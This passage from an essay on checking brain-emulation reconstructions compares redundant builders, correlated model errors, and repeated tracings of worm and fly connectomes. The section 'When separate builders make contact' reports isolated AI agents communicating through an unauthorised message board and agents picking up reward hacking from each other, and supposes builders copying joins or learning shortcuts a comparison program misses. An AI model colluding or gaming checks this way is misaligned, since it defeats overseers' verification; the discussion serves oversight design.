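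Newer results suggest that buying from different companies is a weak safeguard by itself. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies language models used as judges, which compare two answers and pick the better one. On one benchmark, the errors of leading judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own Gemini judges. Pairing a leading judge with a weaker open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. However, lower correlation did not always make the vote more accurate, because the weaker judges were wrong more often.

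Correlations of this size greatly reduce what extra opinions are worth. If every pair of $N$ estimates has error correlation $\rho$, their average is only as good as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimation, errors from different small models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and by the formula no number could be worth more than 1.7. Votes can even do harm. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a case in which the majority of 15 models scored 84.3 percent while the best one alone scored 90.5. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, *Do Large Language Models Know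 Colombian Law?* (2026) found.

Even good data on how often pairs of systems fail together can miss a cause of failure shared by the whole group. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. But Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails. A laboratory that measured how often pairs of its builders failed together could therefore underestimate how often all of them would.

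### When separate builders make contact

All of these studies concern versions built without contact between their builders. Knight and Leveson could rely on instructions and the roughly 3,000 miles between the two universities to keep their programmers separate. AI builders may share computers, storage and tools, and some will look for ways to communicate through them. In August 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) showed experimentally that agents which rarely cheat alone often start to cheat after seeing another agent get away with it.

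For a brain map, contact between builders would be worse than ordinary correlation, because it could create agreement where they would otherwise have differed. One builder could copy another's joins, or several could learn which shortcuts the comparison program misses. Either would make their maps look unusually consistent. Giving each builder its own machine, account and working storage, and logging everything it reads, would make this harder. The builders should also submit their maps before seeing any disagreements, since a builder that revises its map to match the others is no longer an independent check.

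### What carries over to brain reconstruction

Some of this evidence applies directly to brain emulation. AI builders will write software to align images, count synapses and run the neuron models, and much of that software can have a written specification and test cases. Separately written versions could easily share a mistake in geometry, for instance in the code that decides whether a synapse lies on one cell or its neighbour. The experiments support comparing several versions of such code, but they give little reason to treat the versions as independent.

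Interpreting the images differs from writing the missile program. A careful programmer could work out the correct answer for every input to that program, and 27 of the agents' 48 programs always found it. Many versions shared failures, but no failure was common to all of them. The software experiments therefore have no equivalent of a missing stain or a lost slice, which can make every builder fail. However, software versions can share errors because of an ambiguous specification, which a scan doesn't have. In the 2026 experiment, some Gemini programs failed because the original document didn't make clear how to measure an angle. The nearest equivalent for builders would be the written conventions on, for example, what to count as a synapse.

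Repairing a brain map also differs from repairing a program. Correcting one circle test would remove all 419 failures from a program, but bad joins in a brain map usually have to be fixed one at a time, unless they came from the same flaw in the builder.

The greatest difference is that Knight and Leveson had a reference program, so they could see errors on which their programs agreed. A laboratory comparing two maps of an unknown brain has no such reference and sees only the disagreements. Among the agents' programs, about one pair in seven would have failed together on all 419 inputs. Since the outputs are yes-or-no values and the failures had the same cause, both programs would probably have given the same wrong answer, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

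Coincident failures were ten times the expected count for the students and under four times for the agents on the same problem, and there is no reason to expect either ratio for builders that trace neurons. Measuring this ratio for neuron tracing requires several builders to reconstruct the same piece of tissue, at least part of which someone has already traced very carefully.

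## The same tissue reconstructed more than once

Several groups have reconstructed a piece of nerve tissue more than once from the same images, so any difference between two results must come from the reconstruction. Most of the builders were people rather than AI systems, and most of the comparisons cover a single step, such as tracing fibres or finding synapses. Even so, these comparisons resemble the proposal more closely than any experiment on software does.

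### Fifty tracings of one neuron

In 2011, three neuroscientists in Heidelberg tested how well people agree when they trace the same neuron through images of a rabbit's retina. Tracers marked the middle of each fibre every seven to ten slices, and software joined the marks into a stick figure called a skeleton. A millimetre of fibre took about six hours this way, compared with 200 to 400 hours for outlining it in every image, which made it practical to have one cell traced many times.

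Two of the scientists first traced a cell independently, both starting from its cell body. Over 0.8 millimetres of fibre, their skeletons disagreed at 12 places. At ten of these, one tracer had missed a branch, and the two quickly agreed once they looked again. At the other two, one tracer had stopped where the other had continued along the fibre. One of those was also easy to settle, but the last, where two tips met, took close inspection. Comparison worked very well because nearly all the disagreements were slips that either expert could recognise.

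Fifty people with much less training then traced another cell, which had about 0.6 millimetres of fibre. For each link a tracer drew between two markers, the researchers checked what the others had done there. If a tracer had reached the spot, the researchers counted carrying on as a vote for the link and stopping as a vote against it. They did not count tracers who never reached it.

The researchers counted the votes within random groups of 25. All the voters agreed at 68 percent of locations, and exactly one dissented at another 8 percent. At 10 percent, only one person had traced anything, probably after a wrong turn. At the remaining 14 percent, two or more tracers disagreed with the rest. Several people are unlikely to lose concentration at the same spot, so most of these places were probably hard to read.

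This is the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee's model describes, and fifty tracers gave the Heidelberg group enough data to estimate it.

### Why a majority vote can be the wrong rule

The group's model gives every possible link a detectability, $p_e$, which is the chance that a tracer will draw it. An obvious continuation has a $p_e$ near 1 and an obvious boundary has one near 0. At 0.5, tracers might as well toss a coin. If $N$ tracers reach a place and decide independently, the number $T$ who draw the link follows the binomial distribution:

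$$P(T \mid N, p_e) = \binom{N}{T}\, p_e^{\,T}\,(1-p_e)^{N-T}$$

A handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of $p_e$ at any one place, but the votes from the whole cell show how $p_e$ varies across the tissue. The researchers searched for the distribution of $p_e$ that best predicted how often each combination of votes, such as three out of five, occurred. The best fit had a tall peak near 1 and several smaller peaks at lower values.

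They then used Bayes' rule, starting from this distribution, to work out which values of $p_e$ were likely given the votes on a link. They kept the link if $p_e$ was more likely to be above 0.5 than below it, and deleted it otherwise.

The result often differs from a majority vote. Suppose that 95 percent of candidate links are real, and that each tracer draws a real link with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. If two of five tracers draw a link, the votes alone make it four times more likely to be false than real. But real links outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, so the link has an 83 percent chance of being real. A majority vote would delete it. If only one tracer had drawn it, the chance would be 23 percent and deletion would be right. In the Heidelberg data, the best threshold was well below half the votes.

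This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a join proposed by one builder was real only 9 percent of the time. That calculation started from candidate pairs that were mostly false, whereas a person following a fibre usually finds that it continues. Two laboratories could therefore need different voting rules even if their builders were equally good.

The rule also minimises the number of errors rather than the damage they do. The researchers note that missing one branch typically loses or misassigns thousands of synapses, while missing a spine (a tiny outgrowth that receives signals) affects a few at most. For an emulation, it would make sense to set the threshold by how much of the neuron lies beyond the disputed link.

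### Estimating the errors that remain

The same model gives the chance that the decision about a link was wrong. It is whichever of the two possibilities the rule rejected:

$$p_{\text{err}}(T,N) = \min\{\,P(p_e > 0.5 \mid T,N),\; P(p_e < 0.5 \mid T,N)\,\}$$

In the example with two votes out of five, this would be 17 percent. Averaging over all possible votes gives the expected error rate per decision. Each decision covers about 0.7 micrometres of fibre, and dividing that length by the error rate gives the average distance between errors.

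To check these estimates, the researchers made consensus skeletons from smaller groups of tracers and compared them with the consensus of all fifty.

| Tracers in the group | Mean differences from the consensus of fifty | Mean distance between differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 39 micrometres |
| 5 | 7.2 | 83 micrometres |
| 10 | 2.1 | 281 micrometres |
| 25 | 1.0 | 600 micrometres |

Five tracers only halved the number of differences, while ten reduced it to about a seventh. The best individual tracers differed from the consensus at as few as two places, roughly matching an average group of ten. The worst drew more than four times as much fibre as they should have and strayed into other cells.

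The table probably makes the larger groups look better than they were, because their members had also helped to make the reference. More importantly, an error that most of the fifty made would be in the reference too. The model has the same weakness, because it assumes that a real link always has a $p_e$ above 0.5 and a false one below it, so that enough tracers will always converge on the truth. The researchers acknowledged that this assumption is probably not entirely correct. Where a failed stain makes nearly everyone join two fibres, $p_e$ will be close to 1 and the model will assign high confidence to a false link.

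Extra tracers are also a poor substitute for good images. When the group halved the resolution of another set of images, tracing became much less reliable. (Adding random noise did no harm, and people made slightly fewer errors, possibly because they paid more attention.)

AI builders might gain less from redundancy than these tracers did. Many of the human errors were lapses of attention, which tend to happen at different places for different people. Programs don't get bored, so more of their errors should fall at places that are hard to read, which other programs may also misread. But estimating difficulty from votes would work for programs too, and would identify the places to recheck. For cells in a mouse retina, the group calculated that reducing the errors from about ten per cell to one would take 18 or 19 tracings of everything, or an average of only four if people kept retracing just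 the hard places.

### One worm's images, annotated again

The tracers in Heidelberg did not look for synapses, which are much easier to dispute. The longest record of such disputes comes from *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after marking paper prints of electron microscope images with coloured pens. Xu, Jarrell and colleagues estimated in *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs* (2013) that the work took more than 12 person-years. The map had about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

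*Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) describes how its authors returned to the same material and checked connections against White's notebooks and original images. One region lacked images, so they put the surviving slices back under the microscope and obtained new data on three neurons. This would be impossible with an imaging method that destroys each slice.

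Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*, re-annotated White's prints and found errors in the tracing as well as in the synapses. The 1986 map had assigned part of the path of each of two neurons, DVB and PVT, to the other. It had also switched the left and right members of another pair at a single slice. As with the moved branch in the toy example, these swaps do not change the number of neurons or fibres. Cook and colleagues also could not confirm some of the muscle junctions that White had reported.

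The earlier revision has 2,194 chemical connections from one neuron to another, and *Revising clustering and small-worldness in brain networks* (2024) counts 3,709 in the 2019 map, about 70 percent more. *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* counts 2,990 connections in the earlier revision and 6,334 in the 2019 map, but this comparison overstates the increase because the larger figure includes connections to muscles and other organs.

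Some of this increase comes from Cook and colleagues recording synapses in places White's group had not scored. Some of it may be error. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* explains that the slow chemical treatment White's group used preserved the fine structure inside cells poorly. A synapse in these images is often just a dark patch near the membrane, and a stray deposit of stain can look similar. According to the paper, anyone who annotates the images again without rigorous criteria risks finding synapses that aren't there.

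The larger map is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and mapping another worm cannot settle which is right. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021) found in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* that about 43 percent of the connections between cells differ between genetically identical worms, so a connection missing from one animal may have existed in another.

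Agreement looks much better at a coarser level. *The connectome of the Caenorhabditis elegans pharynx* (Cook, Crouse and colleagues, 2020), which updated the map of the worm's feeding organ, confirmed 50 of the 53 chemical connections between cell classes reported in 1976. But a connection between two classes counts as confirmed if any cell in one connects to any cell in the other, so this test would miss many errors that matter to an emulation.

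Reconstructing the images in a different way can expose some impossible synapses. *A multi-scale brain map derived from whole-brain volumetric reconstructions* (Brittin, Cook and colleagues, 2021) uses White's images of an adult and a young worm to map every place where two fibres touch in the nerve ring, the main part of the worm's brain. It then combines these contacts with the synapses that Cook and colleagues had scored. Any synapse scored between two cells that never touch must be a mistake, although contact doesn't prove that a synapse is real.

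How much the disagreements between maps matter depends on what the maps are used for. *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization* analyses general patterns in the worm's wiring, and its results stayed substantially the same when its authors replaced the newest map with an older one. An emulation has to use each connection individually, so it could be much more sensitive to these disagreements.

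### Two people scoring the same synapses

The maps of the worm differed in coverage, tools and criteria. Xu and colleagues removed most of those differences by having two people score the same 119 synapses in a male worm with the same software. The two agreed completely on only 41 percent. For another 25 percent they disagreed about the size of the synapse, measured by how many slices it spanned, and for 20 percent about a receiving cell. Only one of them had marked the remaining 14 percent.

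Capture-recapture, a method used to count fish in a lake, suggests that the two people together missed very few synapses. Only one person found about 17 of the 119 synapses (14 percent). If each person found half of those 17, the estimated total is fewer than 120. The true total is probably higher, since faint synapses are hard for everyone to find.

Many of the differences cancelled out when Xu and colleagues added up the synapses between each pair of cells. Three people independently reconstructed one neuron with 420 chemical synapses and 55 partners. Their totals for the strength of a connection, measured in slices, typically differed by only one or two. Xu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty at about 10 percent for weak connections and 2 percent for the strongest. This is encouraging for an emulation whose connection strengths depend on totals, although two emulations would still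 be wired differently if one builder missed a weak connection entirely.

Having a second person review finished work tends to produce much more agreement than having two people reconstruct the tissue independently. In *A resource for the Drosophila antennal lobe*, a study of part of a fly's brain, a second proofreader checked roughly 2,900 connections that rested on a single synaptic contact and rejected only 58. That is a good result, because these were the weakest connections in the map. But a reviewer who starts from a list of marked synapses can only reject false ones, not find those the first person missed, and may be inclined to accept the existing marks. Two builders working independently from the unmarked images avoid both problems.

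### Nine versions of a fly's compass

Xu and colleagues found that repeated tracings of their neuron were more alike than matching neurons on the left and right sides of one worm, so measurement error was smaller than natural variation. The gap between measurement error and natural variation is much narrower in at least one fly circuit.

A fly keeps track of which way it is facing with a ring of neurons near the middle of its brain. A bump of activity sits at one position on the ring, moves round as the fly turns, and persists in the dark. In *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) compared nine versions of this circuit, each with 409 to 434 neurons. Four versions came from different flies. The other five were reconstructions of the same flies with only one step changed: the filter that removes weak connections, the amount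 of proofreading, or the synapse detector.

To compare two versions, Yad and Nabila gave each neuron an angle on the compass. For each type of connection $p$, such as those from one class of neuron to another, they worked out what share of its strength went to neurons at each angular distance. Call this share $m_p(k)$, where $k$ is one of eight 45-degree bins. The distance between versions $a$ and $b$ is

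$$d(a,b) = \sum_p w_p \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left| m_p^a(k) - m_p^b(k) \right|$$

where the weights $w_p$ reflect how important each type of connection is and add up to 1. A distance of 0.09 means that, on average, 9 percent of the connection strength lies in a different bin. Because the measure uses shares, a detector that found twice as many synapses everywhere would make no difference.

| What changed | Distance | Compared with the smallest difference between flies |
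|---|---|---|
| Filter, male fly | 0.022 | 20% |
| Filter, female brain | 0.038 | 35% |
| Proofreading, male fly | 0.000 | 0% |
| Proofreading, female brain and nerve cord | 0.104 | 96% |
| Synapse detector, female brain | 0.084–0.090 | 78–83% |
| The fly | 0.108–0.212 | 100–196% |

Changing the synapse detector for one fly therefore changed the wiring map about four-fifths as much as switching to the most similar other fly, and nearly three times as much as deleting a random tenth of the connections, which gave a distance of 0.032. Among the neurons that track direction, 26 to 34 percent of the connections in either detector's map appeared in only one of the two. On three other measures of distance, the detector's effect was 56 to 115 percent of the smallest difference between flies.

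Proofreading had a less consistent effect. It made no difference in the male fly because people had already finished proofreading this circuit before the earlier release. In the female brain and nerve cord, its effect ranged from 15 to 96 percent of the smallest difference between flies, depending on the measure.

One detector is several years older than the other, and the newer one may be correcting its mistakes, so these figures do not show that the two are equally good. The effect also comes from a single fly. However, both detectors worked with the same 433 traced neurons. Two builders who each did the whole reconstruction would also trace the neurons separately, and their results would probably differ more.

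The comparison also weakens claims about differences between individual brains. Three groups made the four maps of different flies, so some of the differences between the maps probably reflect the groups' methods rather than the animals. To tell whether two emulations differ because their originals did, a laboratory would first need to know how much two reconstructions of the same brain can differ.

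### Moving a model from one version to another

Yad and Nabila also tested whether these differences affect a working model. They built a network from each of the four flies' wiring, giving each neuron a continuous level of activity rather than spikes. Each network received a direction for five time steps and then had to keep it in memory. Training adjusted the gain of each neuron or cell type, which is how strongly it acted on its targets, but did not change the map of connections. After 40 steps, the trained networks were off by only 0.3 to 1.6 degrees.

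When Yad and Nabila moved the trained settings to another fly's wiring, matching the neurons one to one, the median error rose to between 82 and 92 degrees, where random guessing would give 90. Transfer also failed within the same fly, as networks trained on the male fly's wiring had errors of 13 to 74 degrees on a version of that wiring that kept more of the weak connections.

These failures reflect the trained models more than the wiring, because the models were so sensitive to small changes that they would have failed on any other map. To hold a direction without fresh input, a network has to reproduce its activity almost exactly at every step. A quantity multiplied by 0.99 at each step loses a third of its value in 40 steps. This is why changing every connection by just 1 percent produced errors of 10 to 28 degrees in networks on their own wiring.

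In the more informative test, Yad and Nabila used sturdier networks that they had trained with random disturbances. These networks were less precise, typically off by about 12 degrees on their own wiring. After moving each network to another version, they refitted about 30 gains, one for each cell type. Refitting cut the median error from 45 to 8 degrees where only the filter had changed. Where the synapse detector had changed, the median fell only from 83 to 61 degrees, although a third of the networks ended below 30. For networks moved to another fly, it fell from 88 to 57 degrees, and a fifth ended below 30. Adjusting whole cell types can apparently compensate for a different filter, but usually not for a different detector.

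This evidence is preliminary. It covers one small circuit and one task, in which the fly never turns. Yad and Nabila preregistered their tests between flies, but not the comparisons within one fly, the training with disturbances or the refitting, so the results most directly relevant to redundancy are exploratory. Other kinds of model might cope better with a change of wiring.

Two builders of an emulation would normally each fit a model to their own map rather than swap settings in this way. In the study, networks trained and tested on the same fly's wiring stored directions almost perfectly, even though the maps differed considerably. In a pilot test, networks still succeeded, with errors of 1 to 5 degrees, after the researchers had moved 70 percent of the connections. Training had compensated for the differences in wiring, so if several builders tune their emulations until each behaves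 correctly, their agreement on that behaviour is weak evidence that any of them has the right map. Comparing the maps before any tuning would reveal differences that tuning masks.

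## Fruit fly connectomes made by different teams

Researchers have reconstructed few brains more than once, but they have now mapped several fruit flies, whose brains are alike enough to compare neuron by neuron. These comparisons cover far more tissue than the compass circuit and have exposed many errors. However, each map comes from a different fly, so a difference between two maps may be a mistake in one or a real difference between the animals.

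### Four flies and their maps

Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published the hemibrain, the oldest of the four large maps, in 2020. FlyWire, which took an estimated 33 years of proofreading, covers another female's whole brain. The male map of September 2026 and BANC (Brain and Nerve Cord), by Bates and colleagues, also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

| | Hemibrain | FlyWire | Male | BANC |
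|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | about half of a female's brain | a female's brain | a male's brain and nerve cord | a female's brain and nerve cord |
| Imaging | ion beam | thin slices | ion beam | thin slices |
| Neurons | about 25,000 | 139,255 | 166,700 | about 156,000 |
| Synaptic links with both cells identified | 35.3% | 41.9% | 40.1% | 18% |

Janelia imaged its two flies by shaving off a few nanometres of tissue at a time with an ion beam and photographing each new surface. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that imaging the male took seven such machines 13 months, at a resolution of 8 nanometres in every direction. The other two teams cut the tissue into slices and imaged them by passing electrons through them. BANC's images have a finer resolution of 4 nanometres within a slice, but the slices are 45 to 50 nanometres thick.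 Ten of the 7,010 slices yielded no data and another 30 yielded only partial data, though the team never lost two whole slices in a row.

The software differed too, but the four maps are not fully independent. The hemibrain and the male map were made with related methods. Bates and colleagues adopted FlyWire's approach to proofreading and initially trained their synapse detector on the images used to build FlyWire.

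All four maps leave out many synapses. In BANC, 74 percent of the sending sides of synapses belong to an identified neuron, but only 23 percent of the receiving sides do, because many lie on tiny twigs that nobody has joined to a cell. A connection with five synapses in the map may therefore have more than twenty in the animal, and a weak connection may be missing from the map only because nobody attached its twigs.

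### Matching neurons between animals

Two maps of the same scan share coordinates, but maps of two flies must be aligned because the same neuron never lies in exactly the same place in both. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) digitally warped the hemibrain to align it with FlyWire. A program then compared each hemibrain neuron with about 84,000 FlyWire neurons and scored their similarity in shape and position. After checking a random sample of the best matches by eye, the researchers estimated that 99 percent of hemibrain neurons have a very similar counterpart in FlyWire.

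This is good evidence that both teams traced the main branches correctly, since a badly misassembled neuron would rarely resemble anything in another brain. In FlyWire, for example, the segmentation regularly attached the wrong cell body to a set of branches, and some of these swaps remained until late in proofreading. Counting cell bodies would not reveal them.

But a similar neuron isn't necessarily the right one, because many neurons look alike. When Bates and colleagues reviewed BANC's matches by hand, the cell type they settled on differed from that of the program's top match 47 percent of the time. Connections help to decide such cases. Once Schlegel and colleagues had labelled the easy matches, they could describe any other neuron by how many synapses it shared with each labelled type, and compare these profiles across brains. (Choosing matches partly by their connections does tend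 to make the connections look more alike afterwards.)

The team that built the hemibrain had sorted its neurons into 5,235 types by shape. Schlegel and colleagues clearly found 2,920 of these types (56 percent) in FlyWire, and another 664 after merging or splitting them. They could not reliably find the other 1,651 (32 percent).

Nearly all the neurons had counterparts, so the 32 percent figure does not mean that 32 percent of the tracing was wrong. Some neurons were harder to match because the edge of the hemibrain sample had cut them short. But the main problem seems to be that the original experts had only one side of one brain to work from. When they divided similar neurons into types, they drew boundaries that fitted that fly, but the neurons grouped differently in other half-brains.

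Schlegel and colleagues now count neurons as a type only if each is more like neurons in another brain than like any other neuron in its own. In practice, a type must contain roughly equal numbers of neurons from the hemibrain and from each side of the FlyWire brain. This makes types more reliable by ignoring whatever is peculiar to one animal, but an emulation of that animal would need those peculiarities.

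### Which connections recur

Using the shared types, Schlegel and colleagues checked whether a connection between two types in one half-brain also exists in another. 53 percent of the hemibrain's connections also appear in FlyWire. Even within the FlyWire fly, only about 60 percent of the connections on one side of the brain also appear on the other.

Strong connections are much more consistent. A connection with more than ten synapses in any half-brain appears in the others over 90 percent of the time. Connections this strong make up only 16 percent of the total but contain about 79 percent of the synapses. The flies therefore have little more than half of their connections in common, but those shared connections contain most of the synapses.

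A connection found in both connectomes may still differ greatly in strength. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain average 29 in FlyWire, but a quarter have fewer than 13 there, and one in twenty has only one or two.

All these figures, like those for the worm's feeding organ, describe connections between cell types rather than between individual cells. *Imprecision in Vision* (Wernet and Silies, 2026), a review of the fly's visual system, concludes that cells of the same type commonly differ in their partners and in their relative numbers of synapses. Comparing types hides this variation, along with any similar errors in the reconstructions.

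### How much of the variation is technical

Schlegel and colleagues simulated errors to see how much of the variation could come from them. They scaled up the number of synapses in each FlyWire connection to allow for synapses that nobody had attached to a neuron, and treated the result as the true count. They then repeatedly drew a random share of those synapses, to imitate incomplete proofreading, and added and deleted some at the error rates reported for the synapse detector.

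A simplified version without the detector errors shows how the method works. Suppose a map shows $n$ synapses in a connection and captures a fraction $c$ of the real ones. The estimated true number is $n/c$, and repeated draws from it average $n$ with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{n(1-c)}$$

If $n$ is 30 and $c$ is 0.4, the estimated true number is 75 and the standard deviation is 4.2. About nine draws in ten fall between 23 and 37, so two connections of identical strength could easily show 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right. Schlegel and colleagues give a real pair with these counts as an example of a difference that noise could explain. The standard deviation is 35 percent of $n$ for a connection with 5 synapses but only 8 percent for one with 100.

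In the full simulation, about 65 percent of left-right pairs fell within the range that technical noise would produce 90 percent of the time. For the weakest connections, the share was close to 100 percent. As a rule of thumb, the researchers say that a difference of 30 percent or less between two connection strengths may be due entirely to technical noise.

The simulation can't identify which individual differences are errors. For weak connections, its range is so wide that real differences would fall inside it too. Differences outside the range can also be errors, because the simulation removes synapses one at a time, while a single split error can remove a whole branch. In one case, the neuron DNp42 receives 34 synapses from one cell type on FlyWire's right side but none on the left or in the hemibrain. Schlegel and colleagues think this may well be an accident of development. Comparing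 more flies would show how unusual the connection is, but not whether it existed in this fly.

Okuno, Woodward and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectivity, structural connectivity, and inter-individual variability in Drosophila melanogaster*, compared where synapses were detected in the hemibrain and FlyWire. They first adjusted each map's threshold for accepting a synapse until both maps had about 11.4 million in the region they compared. The hemibrain had more in the mushroom bodies, which are centres of learning and memory, and in the navigation centre, while FlyWire had more in visual areas. Both maps came from young adult females of the same strain, so Okuno and colleagues suggested that the differences reflected how accurately each team had detected synapses rather than differences between the flies.

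In a report that the journal eLife published with the first version, one reviewer pointed out that the hemibrain's mushroom bodies had received far more attention than FlyWire's, which would explain the surplus there without any difference in detection. The same reviewer could not tell which synapses the study had counted, and suspected that the FlyWire data extended beyond the hemibrain's borders. Another reviewer objected to tuning the thresholds by how well the wiring matched recordings of brain activity, because nobody knows how closely the two should match. In May 2026 eLife still rated the evidence in the revised paper "inadequate", citing the paper's neglect of neurotransmitters and problems with its network analysis.

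Uneven proofreading is also a technical cause, so the first objection disputes the explanation more than the conclusion. The bigger problem is that the hemibrain and FlyWire come from different flies and were made with different methods, and no choice of threshold can separate the effects of the two. The compass study changed the synapse detector but used the same fly, so it is better evidence that detection alone can make a large difference.

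### What the newer maps confirmed and corrected

The male map largely supports the revised cell types. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 percent of its neurons to a type in at least one earlier map. They revised about 4 percent of FlyWire's neurons, whereas the earlier comparison with FlyWire had led to changes in more than 44 percent of the hemibrain's types. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts neurons and the other counts types, but types based on several half-brains do seem to need less revision.

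The number of cell types found to have the same form in males and females rose from 7,205 in the 2025 preprint to 8,069 in the final version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026).

A third map can also suggest which of two conflicting maps is unusual. In the antennal lobe, the first relay for smells, sensory neurons seemed to provide a larger share of the next neurons' input in the male than in FlyWire's female. Berg and colleagues found that the hemibrain, which is also female, was closer to the male, so they think the difference very likely comes from FlyWire's imaging and segmentation rather than from sex. But the two maps that agree come from the same laboratory and use similar methods, so FlyWire could differ from both and still be correct.

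BANC provides less independent confirmation than its size suggests. Bates and colleagues took most of its cell types from earlier maps or the literature, applying those labels to 147,846 neurons, so its list of types was bound to agree partly with earlier ones. When they rechecked 1,000 of the matches, they estimated that about 7 percent were wrong, mostly because of incomplete proofreading.

After adjustment for differences in overall synapse counts, the strengths of connections between matched types agreed well with the other maps. One exception is the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom bodies, which average about 37 outgoing synaptic links each in BANC, compared with around 200 in FlyWire. Bates and colleagues attribute this to their detector, which starts from the receiving side of a synapse and may miss synapses where that side is indistinct. A newer detector, trained on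 more of BANC's images, finds 259 million links in the same fly, up from 218 million.

### Checking a species and checking an individual

The number of Kenyon cells also differs between flies, and the difference is almost certainly real. FlyWire has 2,580 on the left and 2,597 on the right, while the hemibrain has 1,917 on its one side. The surrounding circuit appears to have adjusted to the larger number. In the type that accounts for most of the surplus, each cell receives input from about six odour channels in FlyWire and about nine in the hemibrain. "Correcting" FlyWire to match the hemibrain would delete more than 1,300 real neurons across the two sides.

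A simple equation shows why comparing animals cannot sort such cases out by itself. Let the measured strength of a connection in fly $a$ be

$$R_a = S + I_a + E_a$$

where $S$ is the typical strength for the species, $I_a$ is this fly's departure from it, and $E_a$ is the reconstruction error. The difference between two flies is then

$$R_a - R_b = (I_a - I_b) + (E_a - E_b)$$

which mixes biology with error. Two reconstructions of the same fly have the same $S$ and $I_a$, so they can differ only through error, although any error they share cancels out as well.

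Averaging many flies gives a good estimate of $S$, but it removes each fly's departures from the species average along with the errors. Suppose these departures are typically 3 synapses and reconstruction errors are typically 4. A builder that ignored the scan and reported the species average for every connection would give every fly the same brain, but it would score better than a builder that used the scan because it would typically be off by only 3 synapses.

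Comparing animals has an advantage over repeated work on a single scan, because where the stain failed in one fly, it probably worked at the matching spot in another. If one map lacks a strong connection that all the others have, someone should check the images again.

This check depends on how closely the animals resemble each other. It works well in flies partly because so many of their neurons are individually recognisable. Of the types that Schlegel and colleagues matched, 59 percent consist of a single neuron on each side of the brain, so each of these neurons has one obvious counterpart in another fly. Nobody knows of any such one-to-one match for the billions of neurons in the human cortex. Comparing a human emulation with maps of other people's brains could show that it had an implausible type of cell or pattern of layers, but not whether it had the right person's memories, to the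 extent that these depend on connections that other people lack.

### The two sides of one brain

A fly's brain is nearly symmetrical, so each side provides a rough second copy of the other within the same animal. FlyWire's counts of neurons that lie wholly within the central brain differ by only 27, or 0.1 percent, between the two sides. Both sides have the same genes and life history. Yad and Nabila found that the left and right halves of the compass circuit in two flies differed no more than random halves of the same neurons did.

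Proofreaders already use this symmetry. Some FlyWire neurons stop abruptly where bundles of fibres cross the midline, and Schlegel and colleagues recovered some of the missing branches by looking at the matching neuron on the other side. A feature found in only one animal, such as FlyWire's extra Kenyon cells, is also more likely to be real if it appears on both sides of the brain.

Comparing the two sides of a brain is less helpful for features found on only one side. Schlegel and colleagues judged that 0.4 percent of central brain neurons had real oddities, such as an extra branch or an unusual route, and forcing the two sides to match would erase these. The male fly's right optic lobe lacks a visual neuron that FlyWire has on both sides. Berg and colleagues later found it in the male's left lobe, so its absence on the right is probably an accident of development. They put the chance of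 such an accident at less than 1 percent per side. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing a neuron on both sides would be less than 0.01 percent.

That multiplication may be reasonable for accidents of development, but it is much less safe for reconstruction errors, because both sides of a brain went through the same staining, segmentation and synapse detection. Berg and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for sex differences in wiring. For each connection, they divided the difference between the male and the female by the variation between the two sides of each brain, so a connection stood out if it was similar on both sides of each brain but differed between the flies.

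About 72,200 (11 percent) of the connections between types that look the same in both sexes stood out in this way. The researchers reviewed the 500 types that appeared most often and changed their minds about fewer than five. They attributed most of the apparent differences to segmentation problems or inconsistent type definitions, and excluded the whole group. A synapse detector that missed half of one kind of synapse throughout a brain would produce the same pattern, because the two sides would agree but both would be wrong. Comparing the sides also could not have revealed that FlyWire's images of the brain were mirrored, which Schlegel and colleagues discovered.

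Schlegel and colleagues recommend using at least three half-brains to define a cell type, partly because variation can be correlated between the two sides of one animal. This is good advice for a catalogue of the species, where the third half-brain can come from any fly. An emulation of one person would need any further evidence about individual connections to come from that person's brain, and the two halves of a human cortex do not match neuron by neuron.

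## Training data and assumptions that builders share

Builders that read the same scan might share errors even if they never communicate, because they learned to interpret brain images from the same labelled examples or because their models leave out the same biology.

### One set of labels, many maps

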